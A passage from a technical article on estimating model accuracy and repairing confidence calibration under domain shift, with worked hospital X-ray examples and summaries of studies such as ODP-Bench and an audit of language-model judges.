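*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on new data from how often pairs of networks agree, without requiring their disagreement rate to equal their error rate. For many groups of networks, accuracy on new data is close to a linear function of in-domain accuracy. When it is, agreement on new data is also close to a linear function of in-domain agreement, with largely the same slope and intercept. Agreement can be measured without labels, so its slope and intercept can be used to estimate those for accuracy.

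Suppose that one pair of networks agrees on 95% of in-domain inputs and 74% of new ones, another pair on 85% and 62%, and the remaining pairs lie on the line through these two points:

$$\text{agreement on new data} = 1.2 \times \text{in-domain agreement} - 0.40.$$

A network with an in-domain accuracy of 90% should then have an accuracy of 1.2 × 0.90 − 0.40, or 68%, on the new data. If the pairs don't lie on a line, the operator can see this without labels and discard the estimate. However, the shared line is an observation about neural networks, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't claim that it is universal. The method also needs several networks, and a hospital may have bought only one.

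### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (October 2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset and method, they ranked the models by the method's score and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order. The table shows the four methods they consider the best overall, along with DoC. The averages are calculated here from the published correlations.

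| Method | What it measures | Average rank correlation | Datasets with a correlation above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Share of answers with confidence above a threshold | 0.68 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement | Agreement between networks, using the shared line | 0.67 | 20 of 29 |
| COTT | Distance between predicted labels and in-domain label frequencies, with a threshold | 0.59 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Whether answers survive small changes to the image | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |
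| DoC | Change in mean confidence | 0.26 | 5 of 29 |

These rankings matter to someone choosing a model for a new site, but an operator who already has a model needs to know how accurate it is. As Yu and colleagues describe it, their version of DoC uses only the change in confidence and ignores each model's in-domain accuracy. It therefore ranks models by how much accuracy they seem to have lost, not by how accurate they still are, which may partly explain its poor result. On RxRx1, the microscope images of cells, DoC had a rank correlation of −0.74. But Garg and colleagues found that DoC's estimate of a network's accuracy on the same dataset was off by only about six points.

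Earlier studies relied heavily on corrupted images, which are among the easiest cases. Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none did on Terra Incognita or iWildCam, the two sets of wild-animal photographs. Natural shifts can be easy too, as nine methods also exceeded 0.7 on NICO++, a set of objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. This is possibly because a new background changes the inputs but has little effect on how they relate to the labels.

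The methods did worst on three datasets in which a misleading feature is reliable for most of the training data but fails for one group. One of them is CelebA, a set of portraits in which most of the blond people are women. Networks trained on it tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. On CheXpert, where the test group consisted of ill women, ATC's estimates had a correlation of 0.05 with accuracy and agreement's had a correlation of −0.53, so networks that agreement ranked higher tended to be less accurate. A network that confidently predicts "healthy" for these patients appears reliable even though it is wrong. When Yu and colleagues tested the methods on single categories of another dataset, without a strong misleading feature, the failures disappeared.

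They also examined whether agreement works only when the networks are calibrated, as the theorem about disagreement might suggest. Calibration was much worse than in-domain on both RxRx1 and ImageNet-R, and much worse on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R. Yet ranking the models by agreement worked slightly better on RxRx1, with a correlation of 0.979 against 0.926. This is possible because calibration is enough to make disagreement equal to the error, but disagreement can rise and fall with the error without being equal to it. Two datasets are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they do show that high calibration error on a new domain doesn't by itself make label-free accuracy estimation useless.

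### Why accuracy estimation is no shortcut

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no tasks, a perfect method for estimating a model's accuracy without labels could also be used to calibrate it without labels, and vice versa. This holds even though estimating accuracy requires only one number, while calibration requires a correct probability for every score. Both problems are also equivalent to quantification, which means estimating what share of an unlabelled group belongs to a class, such as the share of patients who are ill.

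A perfect accuracy estimator also solves quantification, which here means finding how many patients are ill. Suppose a classifier answers "ill" for 60 of 100 patients and "healthy" for 40, and the estimator gives accuracies of 90% for the first group and 80% for the second. Then 54 patients in the first group and 8 in the second are ill, for a total of 62. A perfect quantifier, in turn, solves calibration, because the share of ill patients among all those with the same score is the calibrated probability for that score. And a perfect calibrator gives the accuracy, because the average calibrated probability of illness among patients classified as ill is the share of those answers that are right, as is the average probability of being healthy among patients classified as healthy.

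These arguments need an estimator that is right for every subgroup. An estimator can be right for the whole test set without providing calibration, perhaps because its errors in different subgroups cancel. That is why ATC can estimate the accuracy of a badly calibrated model well. But a method that worked for every group of patients under every shift could also be used to recalibrate the model. Moreo adapted existing methods for each problem to the other two, and reports that the adapted methods were often competitive with dedicated ones. His experiments covered covariate shift and changes in label frequencies, and many of the methods assume one or the other.

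### One set of X-rays, two accuracies

Every method needs some such assumption. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the relation between inputs and labels in that data can also be determined. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and unlimited unlabelled data from the new domain. Their proof takes two possible relations that both fit everything known and constructs a classifier whose accuracy differs between them.

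An invented example shows how this can happen with an ordinary classifier. Half of the patients at a training hospital are ill. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the model predicts "ill" whenever the shadow is present. Its accuracy is 80%. Of the patients with a shadow, 75% are ill, and of those without one, 87.5% are healthy. The model's confidence matches these figures, so it is perfectly calibrated.

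At a new hospital, the shadow appears on 36% of X-rays instead of 60%. There are at least two explanations:

| | The inputs have changed | The disease is rarer |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Chance of illness, given the X-ray | Chance of a shadow, given illness or health |
| Patients with a shadow | 36% | 36% |
| Patients who are ill | 35% | 10% |
| Mean confidence | 83% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 72% |

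The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both columns, so any method that uses only them and the training data must give the same estimate for both. Mean confidence is exactly right if the inputs have changed, but 11 points too high if the disease is rarer. A method designed for changes in label frequencies would give 72%, which is right only in the second case. If neither explanation is assumed, shadows could have any relation to illness, so the accuracy could have any value.

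Information from outside the model might settle the question, but more X-rays wouldn't. If the hospital's records show that about one patient in ten has the disease, they rule out the first explanation, which requires 35% of patients to be ill.

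## Can confidence still pick out the individual mistakes?

An operator who can't estimate a model's accuracy at a new hospital may still find its doubtful answers. If wrong answers mostly have lower confidence than right ones, a radiologist who reviews the least confident cases will catch most of the mistakes. Confidence can still rank answers this way after a domain shift that ruins calibration. But the error rate above a fixed threshold can rise sharply, and a model that relies on a misleading feature can even be most confident in its wrong answers.

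### Ranking and calibration are independent

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If its confidence is 0.95 on every right answer and 0.85 on every wrong one, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. With the two values in separate bins, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.37. If its confidence is instead 0.60 on every answer, its ECE is zero, but confidence can't be used to tell which 40 answers are wrong.

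With ties counting as half, the AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

The AUROC is 1 for the first set of values and 0.5 for the second. A strictly increasing change to the confidence values keeps them in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC, but it can change the ECE substantially. In the first example, replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0 would reduce the ECE from 0.37 to zero.

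With two labels, temperature scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence. With more labels it can reorder some answers, because confidence depends on the scores of all the labels. Suppose the top label leads a single serious rival by 1 on one image and leads two rivals by 1.6 each on another. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.71. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 0.88 and 0.92, so the order flips. Such flips don't reliably help. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that temperature scaling did not make mistakes easier to detect.

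Rounding confidence values can badly damage their ranking with little effect on calibration. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noticed this in a Vision Transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. With 32-bit numbers, the software rounded 82% of the model's confidence values to exactly 1, and these ties lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. With 16-bit numbers, the AUROC was 0.69. Values that round to 1 are within 0.001 of it, so rounding them hardly changes the ECE.

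### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls.

Suppose ten answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Answering only the top three gives a risk of zero, answering the top six gives 17%, and answering all ten gives 40%. There are 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

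The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the risk averaged over all thresholds. Here it is 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ranking and about 0.40 for a random one. Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. Jaeger and colleagues prefer it because a change in training that adds easily detected mistakes can raise the AUROC while making the system worse.

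### Why a threshold may not transfer

A hospital usually picks a confidence threshold to keep risk below some limit. In this invented example, the threshold initially accepts 80% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The model then moves to a new hospital, where its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. In one version, the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same. In the other, a strictly increasing transformation raises every confidence value. The AUROC is the same in all three cases.

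| Per 100 cases | Original hospital | New hospital, same confidence | New hospital, higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers above the threshold | 72 | 48 | 57 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Coverage | 74% | 56% | 81% |
| Risk | 2.7% | 14.3% | 29.6% |

The risk is five times as high at the new hospital even if confidence behaves as before, because there are more wrong answers that can pass the threshold. If confidence also rises, the risk is eleven times as high, and the higher coverage looks like an improvement to an operator without labels. Labelling 100 of the answers above the threshold would reveal the problem, because the operator would expect to find about 14 mistakes in the first case or 30 in the second, instead of 3.

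The hospital may not be able to bring the risk back to 2.7% by setting a stricter threshold. Right answers would have to be 24 times as likely as wrong ones to pass it, whereas four times was enough before. Such a threshold may leave very few cases for the model to answer, or may not exist.

### A transferred threshold in video models

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) provide a real case in *Have I Seen Enough?*, which studies language models that answer questions about video and must judge, during a live stream, whether the evidence for an answer has appeared yet. They trained a probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal activations, to estimate the probability that a stretch of video contains the evidence. Although this estimate differs from the model's confidence in an answer, it is also a probability that a system compares with a threshold.

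The probe was trained on one collection of videos, where 68.8% of the stretches contained the evidence, and applied unchanged to an external benchmark, OVO-Bench, where only 13.1% did. Its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.783 to 0.748. A probe trained on OVO-Bench itself reached 0.832, so most of the original probe's ranking ability carried over. With only 42 videos, however, the estimate is uncertain by about five points either way. Calibration was poor, with an ECE of 0.81. At the original threshold of 0.5, the probe was right on 14% of the stretches, compared with 87% at a threshold chosen on OVO-Bench.

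Those two accuracies make the threshold look more important than it was. At the original threshold, the probe reported evidence in 99.3% of stretches, so its accuracy was close to the share of stretches that contained evidence. The best threshold gave an accuracy of 86.8%, but always answering "no evidence yet" would have given 86.9%. Ben-Ami and colleagues call the gain from a new threshold "entirely a base-rate effect". In five other tests with equal numbers of stretches with and without evidence, using the original threshold lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

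The changed base rate doesn't explain all of the ECE. The probe's mean score on OVO-Bench was 0.939, while the true share of positive cases was 0.131. The difference, 0.808, equals the ECE, so the scores were too high in practically every bin. A logistic regression's mean score normally matches the share of positive cases in its training data, which was 0.69. If OVO-Bench had differed only in having fewer positive cases, the mean score would have fallen below 0.69, so the base rate can account for at most 0.56 of the error. At least 0.25 must come from higher scores on the new footage.

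A ranking that holds up under domain shift is useful only if the system can act on it. One task was to pick the best moment to answer from several candidates, which needs no threshold. On the Oops! video collection, picking by the probe's ranking gave 67.6% correct answers, compared with 60.6% when picking by answer confidence. The team had trained this probe on other Oops! videos. On a second external benchmark, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.738 but achieved none of the nine-point gain that perfect knowledge of the evidence would have allowed.

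### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar cases

Many systems receive familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and confidence may then rank answers poorly overall even if it ranks them perfectly within each group. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 on right answers and 0.70 on wrong ones at hospital A, and 0.95 and 0.85 at hospital B. The AUROC is 1 within each hospital, but wrong answers from B have higher confidence than right answers from A. With 100 patients from each hospital and accuracies of 90% at A and 60% at B, the pooled AUROC is only 0.52. A strictly increasing change to confidence is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the same change applies to every input, and these two hospitals would need different corrections.

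Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) observed a milder version of this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other question sets. Accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the others. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time if the question came from SQuAD and 45% otherwise. The system therefore answered too many of the unfamiliar questions relative to the familiar ones.

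The system could answer 48% of the questions in the mixtures while keeping its answers 80% accurate, whereas a perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have thrown away many correct answers, since the model got 40% or more right on four of the five other sets. Kamath and colleagues raised the share it could answer to 56% with a small second model that predicted whether each answer was right. The second model used the passage length as well as the original probabilities, and its training data included a different unfamiliar question set. Without the passage length, which varies between question sets, the share was 52%.

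On test data from a single source, the second model had almost no advantage over plain confidence. This suggests that the shift mainly made confidence less comparable between sources, though it doesn't show that confidence ranked the answers well within each one.

### A benchmark across kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues compared many ways of scoring confidence on image datasets with several kinds of shift. The table gives the AURC, as a percentage, for ordinary softmax confidence from a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer.

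| Dataset and shift | Convolutional, in-domain → shifted | Vision Transformer, in-domain → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new camera sites | 6.2 → 7.0 | 8.6 → 7.1 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 1.0 → 14.3 | 0.01 → 6.3 |
| BREEDS, new kinds within each class | 0.8 → 17.5 | 0.2 → 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100, new kinds within each class | 7.0 → 23.0 | 1.4 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 7.0 → 28.9 | 1.4 → 6.9 |
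| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 0.6 → 9.3 | 0.1 → 1.0 |

Apart from iWildCam, the average risk rose several-fold. But AURC would rise even if the ranking stayed perfect. For a model with prediction error $e$ and a perfect ranking, it is approximately

$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e),$$

which grows from 0.5% to 9.4% as the error goes from 10% to 40%. The table therefore shows that selective prediction became less safe, but not how much of the loss came from a worse ranking.

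No alternative beat softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts, whether that confidence came from a single prediction or an average over dropout runs. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the images belonged to none of the model's classes and came from an unrelated dataset. On images from the new hospital in Camelyon17, one such method, which measures distance from the training data, gave the Vision Transformer an AURC of 9.5%, compared with 6.3% for softmax confidence.

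Testing on familiar data was also a poor way to choose a method. Dropout lowered the Vision Transformer's already low AURC on familiar Camelyon17 slides, but its AURC with dropout was 30.4% at the new hospital.

### When better calibration makes mistakes harder to find

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training methods known to improve calibration also help detect mistakes. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table shows their results for a 110-layer ResNet on familiar CIFAR-10 images.

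| Training | AUROC | AURC | Wrong answers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 1.0% | 45.0% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 1.1% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 1.5% | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 2.5% | 44.8% |

Label smoothing more than doubled the average risk. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often make average confidence match accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, if training lowers confidence mainly on right answers, average confidence gets closer to accuracy, but the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrinks.

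The harm from label smoothing depends on the confidence threshold. At a lenient threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, label smoothing let through no more mistakes than ordinary training. Most of its loss in AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where some of the mistakes are among the network's most confident answers. This would most affect a hospital that automates only its most confident cases.

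A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that many popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also make mistakes harder to detect. Both papers instead recommend training methods that look for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes do little harm to performance. Zhu and colleagues found that these methods improved both calibration and the detection of mistakes.

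### Choosing between an accurate model and a calibrated one

Minderer and colleagues asked which model a practitioner should choose for selective prediction if one is more accurate and another better calibrated. They charged a fixed cost for each case the model refers to a person and a higher one for each mistake it makes:

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of a mistake} \times \text{mistakes} + \text{cost of a referral} \times \text{referrals}$$

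One of the two BiT networks had a prediction error 8 points lower, while the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower cost at every referral rate up to 70%. The more accurate model also had a lower cost in most other pairs in most practical settings, both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. In one pair, the differences were the same size, with one model's error 3 points lower and the other's ECE 0.03 lower, and the more accurate model still usually had a lower cost.

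The comparison favours accuracy partly by design. It gives both models the same referral rate, so they differ only in how many mistakes they make on the cases they keep. That number depends on a model's accuracy and on how well its confidence ranks the cases, so a strictly increasing change to either model's confidence would not affect it.

Calibration would matter more if the practitioner set the threshold by weighing the harm of a mistake against that of a referral. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten, so the confidence threshold should be 0.9. At that threshold, an overconfident model would answer too many cases that it should refer. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that real cost structures may give different results. Their finding applies best to a clinic that can review a fixed number of cases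 a day and takes the least confident ones.

### When the ranking fails too

Confidence can rank mistakes above correct answers if the same feature causes both the mistakes and the confidence. In the earlier example of technicians' marks on X-ray films, the model was right on 95% of marked films at its original hospital and 50% at a new one, with a confidence of 0.95 at both. Suppose technicians mark half of the films at each hospital, and the model is right on 75% of unmarked films, with a confidence of 0.75.

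| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on all films | 15% | 37.5% |
| Prediction error above a threshold of 0.9 | 5% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.37 |

At the original hospital, the threshold cuts the error by two thirds. At the new one it raises the error, because the model keeps the marked films and refers the unmarked ones, on which it is more reliable. Neither moving the threshold nor applying a strictly increasing correction to the confidence can help, because both leave the films ranked in the same wrong order. To correct the ranking, the operator would need to know which films are marked.

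The networks that confidently classified blond men in portraits as not blond made mistakes of this kind. Ben-Ami and colleagues observed a related reversal on OVO-Bench, where the video model's confidence in its answers had an AUROC of 0.35 for telling whether the evidence had appeared. The model tended to be more confident when the evidence was absent. This can happen when a model relies on expectations, such as confidently giving an object's usual colour before the object has appeared. That guess may be right, so confidence may still be better at identifying correct answers than at telling whether the evidence has appeared. But a system that waited for high confidence before answering would often answer before the evidence appeared.

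## Can confidence be repaired for a new domain?

An operator can often make a model's confidence more accurate on a new domain, but how well this works depends on what the operator knows about that domain. If the model is overconfident there, the operator has to lower its confidence by an amount that depends on how much accuracy it has lost. Without data from the new domain, the operator has to guess that amount. With unlabelled data, the operator can estimate it, but the estimate is right only under certain assumptions. Even a few dozen labelled examples are enough for a rough measurement.

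### Fitting the correction on damaged images

A temperature fitted on clean images can leave a model badly overconfident under shift. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) therefore add random noise to the calibration images before fitting temperature scaling or isotonic regression as usual. They use ten noise strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy falls in even steps to chance. They tested the corrections on other distortions, such as rotation and fog. The table averages their published ECE values over four CIFAR-10 networks and seven ImageNet networks.

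| Correction | CIFAR-10, fitted on clean images | CIFAR-10, fitted on noisy images | ImageNet, fitted on clean images | ImageNet, fitted on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.159 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.175 | 0.077 | 0.139 | 0.049 |

Without any correction, the averages were 0.223 and 0.113. Results for individual networks varied. Fitting the temperature on noisy images cut one VGG19 network's ECE from 0.158 to 0.053 on CIFAR-10 but raised another's from 0.045 to 0.093 on ImageNet.

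Temperature scaling applies a single temperature to both clean and damaged images. When Tomani and colleagues fitted it on noisy images, the networks' ECE on clean images was about as high as with no correction. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem, probably because it fits a step function, which can change some confidence values a lot and others hardly at all. The table may also make temperature scaling look better than it is. The team pooled all levels of damage before computing the ECE, so underconfidence on mildly damaged images could cancel overconfidence on badly damaged ones.

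### Learning a temperature for each image

A developer with labelled data from several domains can do better than one temperature for all of them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, proceed in three steps:

1. They fit a separate temperature on each labelled domain.
2. They train a linear regression to predict that temperature from the network's internal representation of an image.
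3. For each new image, they use the temperature that the regression predicts.

They fitted this on four domains of RxRx1, the microscope images of cells, and tested it on 14 others. On the new domains, a ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 0.262 without correction, 0.138 with a single temperature and 0.053 with predicted temperatures. Predicted temperatures also reduced the average error of its mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy, from 26.2 percentage points to 4.8. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the ECE was 0.057 with a single temperature and 0.046 with predicted temperatures.

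Because each image gets its own temperature, the method can lower confidence at one hospital and leave it unchanged at another. That could help when a system receives cases from both, because a single increasing correction can't change how those cases rank by confidence. But the regression is fitted only to the domains available, and a new scanner may need a temperature that can't be inferred from them. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls the need for several domains that reliably capture future shifts "highly impractical".

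### Adding a few unrelated photographs

Roschewitz and colleagues compared ways to improve calibration on eight image tasks with natural shifts, including the shift from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. They combined five training methods with ten ways of correcting confidence after training, and trained 420 models.

For single models, the most reliable remedy was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, each labelled as equally likely to belong to any class. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images generally gave a good balance between calibration on familiar and on shifted images. Calibrators fitted with these photographs performed best under shift on all eight tasks, and the choice of calibrator then made no significant difference. Simple temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

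An invented example with two labels shows why unrelated pictures can help. A model has a confidence of 0.95 on each of 1,000 calibration X-rays and is right on 95% of them. It also has a confidence of 0.95 on 100 textures, where the target is 0.5. The best single value for all 1,100 images is

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.95 + 100 \times 0.5}{1100} \approx 0.91.$$

Temperature scaling therefore lowers the model's confidence to 0.91, which makes it underconfident by 0.04 on familiar X-rays. At a new hospital where its accuracy is 80%, its overconfidence falls from 0.15 to 0.11. The textures make the model less confident without providing any information about the new hospital, so they help if the shift is large and do harm if there is little or no shift.

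The experiments showed the same trade-off. On five of the eight tasks, including the chest X-rays, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images. A developer who expects mostly familiar images may reasonably leave the textures out.

Changes to training can also lower confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over the labels. Without any correction after training, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two tasks it halved the ECE of ordinary training. When they also corrected the confidence after training, no training method consistently beat ordinary training.

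Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, try to avoid the trade-off. During training they remove fine detail from some images, so that the network relies less on textures that may change. They also adjust any training step that would worsen calibration on the original images. On unfamiliar Office-Home domains, their method had an ECE of 0.204, compared with 0.365 for ordinary training. However, temperature scaling alone lowered the ECE of ordinary training to 0.151, and combining it with the new method lowered the ECE only slightly further, to 0.139. Accuracy stayed at 34% either way.

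### Correcting an ensemble before averaging

Ensembles were among the best calibrated methods in the early experiments on damaged photographs, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that they still help. Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction the team used. The best results overall came from ensembles of networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data.

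Temperature scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the finished ensemble often gave better calibration on familiar images. Disagreement between the networks probably explains this. If two calibrated networks give "ill" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.1, their average is 0.63. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where networks disagree, which tends to make the ensemble underconfident on familiar images and offsets some of its overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. Fitting a temperature on the finished ensemble removes the underconfidence on familiar images, but also the offset on unfamiliar ones.

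Adding texture photographs often made ensembles worse, especially on familiar images. Both techniques lower confidence, so using them together can lower it too far.

### Reweighting old labels with new images

An operator with unlabelled images from the new hospital can use importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled images that resemble the new ones. If $p(x)$ is the density of an input at the old hospital and $q(x)$ its density at the new one, the weight is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. For any loss $\ell$, such as the squared error of a confidence value,

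$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell].$$

Take the earlier model that is right on 95% of easy images and 60% of hard ones, but now with a confidence of 0.88 on all of them, which matches its accuracy at the old hospital. The share of easy images again falls from 80% to 20%, so they get a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and hard ones a weight of 4. The weighted accuracy is

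$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 0.60 = 0.67,$$

which is its true accuracy at the new hospital. A correction fitted with these weights would lower the model's confidence from 0.88 to 0.67 without a single new label.

The operator doesn't know the densities but can train a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart, as *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) does. If this classifier learned from equal numbers of images from each hospital and gives an X-ray an 80% chance of coming from the new one, the X-ray's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) combines such weights with temperature scaling.

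Importance weighting requires two assumptions, one of which is that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) states both with its proof of the equation for calibration loss. In the earlier example of a shadow on X-rays, this assumption would fail if the disease had become rarer, and weighting would still estimate an accuracy of 83% even if the true figure were 72%.

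The other assumption is overlap, meaning that every kind of image at the new hospital also occurs at the old one. If a kind is missing from the old hospital, there are no labelled examples of it to reweight. Even with overlap, large weights reduce the effective sample size. If the old hospital has 100 labelled images in the example above, its 20 hard images carry 80% of the total weight, and the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives an effective sample size of only about 31.

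Another option is to estimate the new accuracy without labels and lower confidence to match. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) proposes such a correction for networks that classify the points of a graph, and notes that the correction is only as reliable as its accuracy estimator. In the earlier example where ATC estimated 65% accuracy and the true accuracy was 50%, a correction based on ATC would leave the model overconfident by 15 percentage points.

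### An audit of language-model judges

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests several of these remedies on language models that judge other models' answers. Each judge states a probability that an answer is correct. The study fits a correction on one domain and tests it on another, using 13 judges and eight domains, such as mathematics, programming and summarisation. Each domain has only 40 questions, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

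Importance weighting didn't change the average Brier score (here the squared difference between probability and outcome), which was 0.362 with or without the weights. On artificial data that met both assumptions, weighting with the same code lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256. The likely cause of the difference is a lack of overlap, since a classifier could separate the questions of two domains almost perfectly. But Afrin and Shihab didn't test the classifier on questions it hadn't been trained on, which weakens this evidence. With about 40 short texts and many possible words, it might have separated even two samples from the same domain. Still, mathematics problems and programming tasks plainly have little wording in common.

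They also asked what a drop in accuracy between two domains can reveal about calibration. If mean confidence matches accuracy on the old domain, then

$$\text{calibration error on the new domain} \ge |\text{change in accuracy}| - |\text{change in mean confidence}|.$$

This follows from the earlier result that the ECE is never smaller than the absolute confidence gap. However, a small drop in accuracy does not guarantee a small calibration error. Suppose a calibrated judge gives half of the answers a probability of 0.25 and the rest 0.75. On a new domain, the answers given 0.25 might be right 75% of the time, and those given 0.75 might be right 25% of the time. Accuracy would still be 50%, but the calibration error would be 0.50.

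The drop in accuracy weakly predicted whether a correction would transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. (Platt scaling is similar to temperature scaling but also adds a constant to the score.) When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09.

Afrin and Shihab turned the inequality into a test that rejects a correction if its calibration error must exceed 0.10, even after allowing for chance. With 1,024 labels per domain, it caught only 13% of the bad corrections. The test subtracts six margins of error, each about 0.056 at that sample size, so the measured difference between the two changes must exceed about 0.43 before it rejects a correction. Part of the problem is the comparison with the old domain. An operator who has labels from the new domain can get a tighter bound by comparing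 mean confidence with accuracy there.

The same labels can also be used to correct the confidence. The table shows the average change in Brier score and how often each correction made the score worse.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 labels from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
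| Temperature scaling | 24 labels from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 labels from seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Recalibrating with 16 labels from the new domain worked slightly better than using 168 from outside it, though the intervals overlap widely. Temperature scaling with labels from one other domain worked better than Platt scaling with labels from the new domain, possibly because temperature scaling fits only one number, which is easier to estimate from so few examples.

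### How to spend 100 labels

Suppose that a model had an error rate of 10% at its original hospital. Radiologists at a new hospital label 100 randomly chosen X-rays, and the model is wrong on 20 of them. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} = 0.04,$$

so the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 28%. The operator can conclude that the model makes more mistakes than before. With 25 labels and five mistakes, the interval would be 4% to 36%, which still includes 10%.

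The same labels also show whether the model is overconfident. If its mean confidence is 0.92, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.12, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.20, which is good evidence that calibration is poor.

A hundred labels are still too few to measure the ECE itself. A perfectly calibrated model that is right on 80% of the images in each of 15 equal bins would have a measured ECE of about 0.12 by chance alone. Reducing that to 0.02 would take about 3,800 labels.

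Whether to refit the correction depends on how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. Refitting brings mean confidence close to the measured accuracy, which typically differs from the true accuracy by about 0.03 with 100 labels and 0.08 with 16. Sixteen labels are therefore worth using on a model that is overconfident by 0.20, but could easily make calibration worse for one that is overconfident by 0.05. The judges in the audit had an average ECE of 0.39 before correction, so even a rough correction helped.

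The first labels should go to a random sample of all cases. The labels radiologists already produce when reviewing the model's least confident answers would overstate its error rate if confidence ranks the cases well. Further labels are most useful for answers above the confidence threshold, since nobody otherwise checks those. If 100 such answers contain no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that their error rate is below about 3%. The operator can wait to measure the ECE until labels are plentiful.

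### Monitoring, thresholds and when to stop

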